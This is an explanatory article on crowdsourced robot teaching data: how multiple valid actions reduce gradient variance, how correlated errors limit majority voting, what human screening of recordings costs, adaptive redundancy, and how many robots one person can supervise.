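Song and colleagues trained policies on one, two, five or ten actions per state, including the expert's. They tested most tasks with several amounts of data and gave each policy 25 attempts. The table averages the success rates for each task. The last column shows results when random variations on the expert's action replaced the crowd's nine actions.

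| Task | 1 action | 2 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions | 10, random variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 12% | 52% | 76% | 76% | 4% |
| Insertion | 52% | 67% | 66% | 74% | 58% |
| Pouring | 52% | 60% | 62% | 84% | 45% |
| Sorting | 23% | 28% | 46% | 62% | 23% |
| Lights | 31% | 46% | 54% | 77% | 54% |
| Average of all tests | 38.7% | 51.3% | 58.4% | 74.2% | 43.3% |

The results for random variations show that the gain did not come simply from more training data. Song and colleagues matched the size of these variations to the differences between people who chose nearly the same action. But they varied each joint independently, which may have produced invalid poses, whereas a person who moves the gripper will usually turn it to suit the new position. The random variations also stayed close to the expert's choice, so they could not include a different target, such as the other cube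 or another light.

The crowd's data also helped policies that learn whole motions. Trained on a base set of expert demonstrations, these policies scored an average of 26 out of 100. Adding more expert demonstrations raised the average to 53, while adding recordings with ten actions per state, which used about the same amount of robot time, raised it to 73.

### Why more valid actions help

During training, a gradient g determines how to change the policy's parameters. Each batch of data gives a slightly different gradient, and the variance has two parts:

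Var(g) = E[Var(g | o)] + Var(E[g | o]).

The first part comes from the different valid actions people could take for the same observation o. The second comes from differences between observations. Song and colleagues prove that averaging over K independent valid actions for each observation divides the first part by K:

Var(g_K) = (1/K) E[Var(g | o)] + Var(E[g | o]).

If differences among valid actions contribute 9 to the total and the other part contributes 1, using ten actions reduces the total from 10 to 1.9. If the contributions are 1 and 9, the total falls only to 9.1. More actions should therefore help most where valid actions differ most.

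The experiments roughly fit this prediction. Going from one action to ten raised success by 22 percentage points on insertion, where all the valid poses were close together, and by 39 points on sorting and 46 on the lights. In the data for sorting and the lights, separate groups of valid actions were typically 12 and 20 cm apart, while actions within a group differed by about 1 cm. An agreement filter that accepted only poses near the most popular one would have thrown out much of this variety. (The lights result is harder to interpret because three of the four lights were already on in that test, leaving only one to press.)

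The number of people may not explain the whole gain, either. The proof weights all actions equally, but the experiments gave the expert's action more weight. With ten actions, the expert's had a weight of 20 and the other nine had 5 each. By the formula (Σw)²/Σw², this reduces variance as much as about 6.8 equally weighted actions would. With five actions, the expert's had a weight of 45 and the other four had 5 each, which reduces variance only as much as 2.0 equally weighted actions. Some of the jump between five and ten actions may therefore come from the change in weights. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other weights.

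The proof also assumes that every action is valid. If a fifth of the actions contain the same mistake, collecting more actions won't change that proportion, and the policy will only learn the mistake more reliably. The result therefore supports variety only among valid actions.

Song and colleagues never trained a policy on the unscreened answers, so their results don't show how much the researcher's screening helped. Their additional experiments compare the accepted actions only with random variations, not with the mistakes people made. The drawer task would be the best place to measure the effect of screening, because at a 51% acceptance rate, an unscreened set of nine crowd actions would include about four that the researcher rejected. On the insertion task, nearly every set would include none.

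### When people agree on a wrong answer

The opposite failure, accepting a shared mistake, is harder to notice because an agreement filter gives that mistake a high score. Van Waveren and colleagues saw this on a small scale when workers copied text from the instructions and their useless answers formed clusters.

A system's interface can also encourage copying. An early version of Legion, the system for steering a robot as a group, showed workers which key the crowd had chosen. According to Lasecki and colleagues, workers learned to press the same key to raise their agreement scores, and the quality of the input fell. The later version showed workers only whether the robot had last followed their input or the crowd's.

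The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability r. Suppose everyone, including the leader, would be right 65% of the time alone. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.65 × (1 − r), which falls below 50% once r exceeds 23%. The majority of a large crowd will then almost always repeat the leader's mistakes, so it will be right 65% of the time, no better than one person.

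People can also make the same mistake without seeing one another's answers, for example because they share a camera view, an ambiguous instruction or confusing controls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, secret voting prevents people from influencing each other's votes but does not make their errors independent.

Suppose the camera shows a cup clearly in 80% of situations, and each person then has a 75% chance of choosing the right action. In the other 20%, the view hides the gap between the gripper and the cup, and the chance is only 25%. Each person is still right 65% of the time overall. With two possible answers, the majority is right this often:

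| People | Independent errors | Errors from the shared camera view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 72% | 71% |
| 7 | 80% | 76% |
| 31 | 96% | 80% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80% |

With three people voting, the camera problem hardly matters. Beyond about thirty, extra votes add almost nothing, because the majority is already right when the view is clear and wrong when it is not. A policy trained on the majority answers would learn the wrong action for nearly every hidden gap. The filter would also reject the correct minority answers and, if it tracks reliability, give less weight to those people's later answers.

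*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a crowd. If γ is the correlation between any two people's chances of being right, n votes vary as much as

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent votes. This can never exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred votes are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. In the camera example, γ is about 0.18, so the limit is 5.7.

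The majority can still be right when the number of effective votes is low. If people were right 55% of the time when the view was poor, a large enough crowd would still get those cases right. *Odds Law* proves that the majority's accuracy has a ceiling below 100% only if the shared cause sometimes makes people worse than chance.

Averages have a similar limit. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent estimates is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose 100 people mark where to place a gripper, each with a typical error of 2 cm. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 0.2 cm. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it will typically be off by 1.1 cm, and asking another 900 people will barely reduce that error.

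Nobody seems to have measured how strongly errors correlate among people who teach robots, but a measurement with language models suggests the correlation could be large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items and had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. People's errors may vary more than those of language models, but contributors to a robot dataset often share an interface and a short training video, which could lead them to make the same mistakes.

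### Making agreement more informative

The simplest precaution is to hide other people's answers until everyone has responded. This prevents direct copying and takes almost no extra effort when people answer separately. But a problem with a shared camera view could still lead everyone to the same mistake. To make that less likely, a team could give people different views of the scene or differently worded instructions.

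Another option is to ask each person for a strategy first, such as going left or right. The filter could then compare each motion only with those of people who chose the same one. Someone who chose left but steered right probably made a mistake, which the filter could not detect from the motion alone. For live control, Lasecki and colleagues similarly suggested grouping workers by strategy and replacing a departing leader with someone likely to continue the same plan.

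The team can keep both strategies as separate groups if there is enough data for each, or choose one if there is not. Song and colleagues had the researcher choose a strategy in advance, which kept the data consistent but meant rejecting other valid actions. They expect that teams with larger datasets could accept any action that is safe, feasible and useful.

But voting on strategies does not show whether a strategy is valid. For that, people have to judge each strategy separately. The five people in the obstacle example split three to two when asked what they would do, but they could all approve both routes if shown each one and asked whether it is safe.

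*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a language task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice in a sentence, which produced 1,933 answers. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the answers, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

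When annotators reviewed their own answers, they approved 88.6% of them. At least two of the other three annotators approved 82.8%. Each pair of sentences had an average of 1.76 different labels before the review. The average fell to 1.50 when counting only labels still approved by the annotators who gave them, and to 1.28 when counting only labels approved by other annotators. The review therefore removed some errors, but much of the disagreement remained valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had chosen sentences that people were known to disagree about, so these figures don't show how common valid disagreement is in general.

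The judges could also make mistakes. One sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the other said inserts could cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. The annotator later rejected this answer, since a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two of the other three judges approved it.

Agreement among judges is also weakest as evidence when a question has only two possible answers. A team that asks judges whether an action is valid, yes or no, may therefore need more judges per action, unless judging a route is easier than choosing one.

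Language models could do some of the judging. *EVADE* (2025) uses them to generate and validate explanations for the same kind of language task. But the nine-model result suggests that a panel of models could all approve the same wrong action.

Song and colleagues suggest using several contributors' judgments to screen robot actions, with a researcher checking only the uncertain ones, but they have not tested this. A simulator can help by showing judges what an action would do, and the CrowdMAPS web page already let people preview a motion and see basic collisions. But the preview includes only the objects in the reconstruction. If a cable is missing from both the reconstruction and the camera view, every judge may approve a route across it, and no one will discover the mistake until the robot tries it.

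## What screening costs in human time

Asking several people the same question, or having a researcher approve every answer, takes time that could be spent collecting more data. A full accounting of a usable contribution includes the time of all contributors and reviewers, any robot time needed for testing, and the damage from errors that get through.

Rejected work adds to the cost as well. If an answer costs c, a review costs e and the reviewer accepts a share a of the answers, each accepted answer costs

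(c + e)/a.

In the CrowdMAPS project, Song and colleagues accepted 98% of the crowd's poses for inserting a pole but only 66% of those for pouring. At about 10 seconds per answer, an accepted pose took about 10 seconds of crowd time for insertion and 15 for pouring. Getting nine accepted poses for one moment of the pouring task would take about 14 answers, and the researcher would have to review them all. To reach the same performance, CrowdMAPS needed about 1.5 times as much human time as recording more expert demonstrations. The method therefore makes most sense where robots are scarcer than people.

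### Expert review of every recording

Automatic filters are meant to replace an expert who watches every recording. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) describes this manual screening for a dataset of 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots. At the end of each day, staff check a random sample and report any problems to the operators. They then go through the remaining recordings, first quickly for frozen or missing video, then in slow motion or frame by frame for twelve kinds of fault. They note the time of each fault, and the team discards the recording or collects it again.

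Dataset papers often describe such procedures in detail but seldom report how long the review took. At one minute per recording, watching all 310,000 would take about 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, and slow-motion review would take longer.

Careful reviewers can also flag useful behavior if their criteria count it as a fault. The RoboMIND criteria do this with second attempts at a grasp, though a policy may need to learn from such recoveries. Some reviewers also spend time looking for faults that a program could find in the robot's logs. In *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), a frame-by-frame manual review rejects recordings in which the robot responds at least 300 milliseconds late or the gripper rapidly opens and closes.

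The closest published price is for labeling. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having people mark and describe each action in a robot video at about $100 per hour of video. At that rate, labeling its full dataset of 16,882 hours would have cost $1.7 million. Accepting or rejecting recordings should cost less, but careful human checking could still easily cost more than the recordings themselves. The Chinese platform pays contributors a base rate of only 20 yuan (about $3) per valid hour.

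Wei and colleagues saved most of this time by having people label a few recordings of each task and using software to copy the labels to the others. The copying costs a tiny fraction of a cent per hour of video. In a test on 100 recordings, the software labeled 69% entirely correctly, compared with 46% for a general-purpose AI model that cost $3.51 per hour of video.

A mistake in one human-labeled example spreads to many recordings. Checks found that 80.5% of recordings were entirely correct when the examples for a task were consistent with one another, compared with 57.4% when they were inconsistent, although some of these inconsistencies reflected real differences in how people had done the task.

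*RoboDrop* (2026) similarly concentrates human effort. For each real-world task, people manually checked only ten of the 100 demonstrations, and the filter used those ten as a reference for scoring the rest. Each check therefore matters more, because a mistake can distort the scores of the other 90 demonstrations.

Small samples also give weak assurance about the recordings nobody watches. Wei and colleagues checked 20 recordings from each combination of dataset and robot. If 5% of a group's recordings contained a fault, a random sample of 20 would include no faulty recordings 36% of the time.

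A team also needs to know whether its reviewers are consistent. *RoboFAC* (2025) describes giving 10% of the items to two reviewers and the rest to one, which adds only a tenth to the review work. The overlap can show how often reviewers disagree, but it can't correct their mistakes on the 90% that only one person sees.

### Sending only doubtful recordings to people

Most recordings pass review, so reviewers spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale Labs tried to reduce this work. In one sample of 4,088 robot demonstrations, 292 (7.1%) had failed review. A program that approved everything would have been right 93% of the time without finding any faults.

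They first gave a vision-language model the whole rulebook and asked it to pass or reject each video. Given full videos, the model caught more of the bad ones but rejected too many good ones. Given a few still frames from each video, it kept more of the good ones but missed most of the bad ones.

Narrower questions worked better. For example, many rejected videos looked normal until the last few frames, which turned green. A model given frames from elsewhere in the video could miss this, so the team always included the final frames and asked specifically about camera faults. This caught most of the green frames and color errors and kept most of the good recordings.

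For first-person videos of people working, simple measurements did better than the vision-language model. A classifier using features such as duration, blur and hand position reached an AUROC of 0.80, and adding the model's answers raised it by only 0.0008.

The classifier can approve the videos it is most confident about and send the rest to people. How much reviewing this saves depends on the fault. When the classifier approved half of the videos, it missed 4% of those with misplaced hands and 17% of those where the person leaned on something for support. When it approved 70%, it missed 52% of the leaning cases. Approving 70% at random would have missed 70% of them, so at that rate the classifier was not helping much with this fault. Tasks that made no sense, such as someone spraying a knife instead of sharpening it, were the hardest to catch because the motion and lighting looked normal.

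Suppose 1,000 videos include 20 in which someone leans. Raising automatic approval from 50% to 70% would save 200 reviews and let through seven more of the bad videos, or one for about every 29 reviews saved. The change is worthwhile only if saving 29 reviews is worth more than catching one bad video.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the probability that a recording is bad is q and a missed error does damage L, a review that always finds the error is worthwhile when

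qL > e.

At a failure rate of 7.1%, screening is worthwhile only if the damage from one bad recording outweighs the time needed for 14 reviews. If software can identify a group of recordings in which only 1% are bad, screening that group is worthwhile only if the damage outweighs the time needed for 100 reviews.

Choghari and colleagues recommend that people confirm every rejection, which keeps false alarms from removing good recordings. Scale Labs sells data services and tested these tools on its own data, so its account is better evidence of how companies organize review than of how well the tools would work elsewhere.

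*HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which people concentrate on recordings with failed checks, uncertain AI labels or unusual statistics. Reviewers may then never see errors that the software makes confidently. A team can estimate how common these errors are by having people check a random sample of approved recordings, or by planting errors. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), which covers robot data produced by an AI agent, plants errors to test its automatic checks, for example by deleting an object from a recording or shifting an event in time. A separate AI agent still reviews every recording, because a generated video can look plausible but contradict its labels.

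Preventing errors also takes time. The ten operators in *IMBench* (2026) each recorded 50 to 60 practice demonstrations of every task before contributing, or at least 500 practice recordings per task. A person then rated each contributed recording from 1 to 5. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes software that scores each recording as soon as it ends and suggests what to do differently. This could stop an operator from repeating a mistake, but the pilot study had only three operators, each working under different conditions.

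### Five votes or one expert

The kitchen-robot study gives enough information to compare voting with expert review. Van Waveren and colleagues paid each worker $7 for helping with three robot failures, or $2.33 per failure. One written rule cost at most $2.33, because the payment also covered explaining the failure and building the rule out of programming blocks.

Asking five people about one failure would therefore cost up to $11.67. If each person is right 65% of the time, a five-person majority vote between two possible answers is right 76% of the time. The four extra answers cost $9.33 and raise accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, or about $81 per additional right answer. They are worth buying only if a wrong rule does more than $81 of damage.

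Alternatively, an expert could read answers one at a time and stop at the first right one. If each answer is right with probability p, this takes 1/p answers on average and costs (c + e)/p. It is cheaper than asking n people to vote when

(c + e)/p < nc, or e < (np − 1)c.

With five voters, the break-even price of an expert check is (5 × 0.65 − 1) × $2.33 = $5.25. With three voters, it is $2.22. An expert who earns $60 an hour could spend just over five minutes on each answer in the first case and just over two in the second. Reading a one-sentence rule should take less time than either. The last row of the table assumes one minute per answer and an expert who never makes mistakes.

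| Method | Cost per failure | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | $2.33 | 65% |
| Three-person vote | $7.00 | 72% |
| Five-person vote | $11.67 | 76% |
| Expert checks answers until one is right | $5.13 | 100% |

The table somewhat understates how well voting works, because the right answer can win more often when the wrong ones differ. But recognizing differently worded answers as votes for the same rule is also a form of review.

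Voting also compares better with expert checks when answers are cheaper. In *Crowdsourcing Task Traces for Service Robotics* (2024), workers earned $2.67 for describing how a robot should do three tasks, or 89 cents per answer. If those answers were also right 65% of the time, an expert check would have to cost less than $2.00 to be cheaper than five votes. The researchers paid only for work they approved, so a worker whose good answers they rejected by mistake could lose 20 minutes' pay, a cost that doesn't appear in the researchers' budget.

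The expert could also write the rule without asking the crowd. At $60 an hour, $5.13 buys about five minutes of the expert's time, which is probably enough to write "if there are no tomato slices, chop a tomato". Having an expert review crowd answers therefore makes more sense when judging an answer is much faster than producing one. This is often true of robot motion, since an expert may recognize a bad grasp in seconds but need several minutes to set up the scene and demonstrate a good one.

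How much to spend on screening also depends on the consequences of a wrong rule. An endless loop of corrections costs little if the system detects it and stops. But the wrong coffee rule could fail in a kitchen with a different layout, and a failure after delivery could easily cost more than $81. An expert who only read the rule and watched it work once might also miss the problem.

### Asking another person only when it helps

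A fixed number of votes wastes money on easy questions. Under adaptive redundancy, the system decides after each answer whether to ask for another. It should do so if

L × (expected accuracy after asking − accuracy now) > expected price of the extra answers,

where L is again the damage done by an error.

The calculation has to include more than the next answer. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, each person is 65% reliable, and one person has responded. A second response by itself leaves overall accuracy at 65%, because if it matches the first, the choice stays the same, and if it doesn't, the two cancel out and the system has to guess. The second response helps only because the system can ask a third person when the first two disagree.

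Asking a third person only when the first two disagree is as accurate as always asking three people. It takes 2.5 answers on average, because the first two people agree 54.5% of the time. At $2.33 per answer, it costs an average of $5.73 instead of $7.00. The extra cost over a single answer is worthwhile if a wrong rule does at least $50 of damage. A best-of-five vote that stops as soon as three people agree takes 4.0 answers on average instead of five. Stopping early means that people can no longer all answer at once.

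CrowdSynth, introduced in 2012, was an early system that planned this way. It worked with Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers classify images of galaxies. According to Kamar's *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, it used 453 computed features of each image to estimate how accurate the software and the individual volunteers were. It then compared the long-term value of another answer with its cost. The number of possible answer sequences grows exponentially, so the planner sampled them instead of checking them all. CrowdSynth matched the full project's best accuracy with 47% of the workers. With a fixed budget, its gains were 2.4 times those from assigning workers at random.

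In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied a more recent way to skip repeated answers. They used more than a million answers to yes-or-no questions about people in street photographs, such as whether someone was on a bicycle. Most questions had about five answers, and 4.2% of answers differed from the majority.

The system estimates the probability that the next person will disagree with the eventual majority, based on the question, the difficulty of the image and the person's record. It cancels the request if that probability is high and at least three people have already answered with little or no disagreement. In a simulation that replayed the recorded answers and updated the predictions every hour, this removed 35% of the answers and saved about 92 hours of work. More than 99.9% of the majority labels stayed the same, and the F1 score, measured against the full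 vote, was 0.997. Updating the predictions only once a day reduced the saving to about 13%.

The system always did better than removing the same number of answers at random, but that is a weak baseline. If every question had five answers and people disagreed independently 4.2% of the time, stopping once three people agreed would save 37% of the answers and never change the result. A prediction model has to beat that rule to justify the extra work.

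Both systems dealt with image labels, which are much easier to compare than robot motions. A pruning rule trained to predict disagreement could also do harm in robotics, since it may cancel the answer of the only person who would have shown the robot another valid route. Liao and colleagues measured agreement with the full vote, so their results don't establish whether the canceled answers were wrong. They acknowledge that a minority answer can still contain useful information.

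The cuts also affected workers unevenly. When the system removed 35% of the answers, 9 of 87 workers lost more than half of their assignments. A platform that pays per answer would cut those workers' income based on predicted disagreement.

### Supervising robots while they work

Live supervision is harder to budget because a robot in trouble can't always wait. If each robot needs real help r times an hour for m minutes, and raises f false alarms that each take v minutes to dismiss, one person can oversee at most

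60/(rm + fv)

robots. With four real problems an hour at two minutes each, the limit is seven robots. Six false alarms an hour at 30 seconds each reduce it to five.

Bad corrections also take up the supervisor's time. If 30% of takeovers leave the robot worse off, as in Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulations, and each of those requires another takeover of the same length, the supervisor in this example could handle only four robots. Even four is optimistic, because alarms arrive at irregular intervals and a supervisor who is already busy can't respond to another.

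A robot that identifies its own blind spots more accurately needs less attention. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' bird game, the request rate was 14% after learning from corrections and 23% after learning from demonstrations. A supervisor who had to answer every request could therefore oversee at most seven birds in the first case and four in the second. Kamar describes a compromise in which the learner asks for advice and the teacher then checks its planned decision. This took less of the teacher's attention than constant monitoring, with similar learning gains.

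There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how many learning robots one person can supervise, and the best recent evidence is indirect. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on five tasks, with up to 96 working at once. It started with human-gated DAgger across many robots.

These corrections raised average success from 36% to 81%. But with collection time per robot held fixed, adding robots eventually stopped helping on phone charging and phone packaging, and it made the policy worse on stool assembly. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may not have been able to monitor and correct so many robots well. They also mention changes in the data as a possible cause, and the experiment can't separate the two.

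The system discarded some of the operators' work. It used an action sequence only if a person had controlled all of it, usually for a full second. It also dropped the start of each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or move abruptly, and ignored the examples with the highest training loss. Yu and colleagues note that a high loss doesn't prove a correction is wrong. Some filtering was probably sensible, though, since operators succeeded only about 81% of the time when they did the five tasks themselves.

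In the second stage of training, operators made no corrections and only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. When an attempt failed, the system searched for similar moments in successful attempts and trained more heavily on those. The average success rate rose from 81% to 97%, and performance generally improved with more robots. On phone packaging, the success rate rose from 79% to 98% with 96 robots. This stage began with policies that corrections had already improved, so it doesn't show that corrections were unnecessary.

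Packing a phone takes the robot two to three minutes, and then someone has to empty the box and put five objects back. If marking the result and resetting the scene take 30 seconds, one person can keep up with about six robots, so a fleet of 96 needs 16 people even if nobody has to correct a robot.
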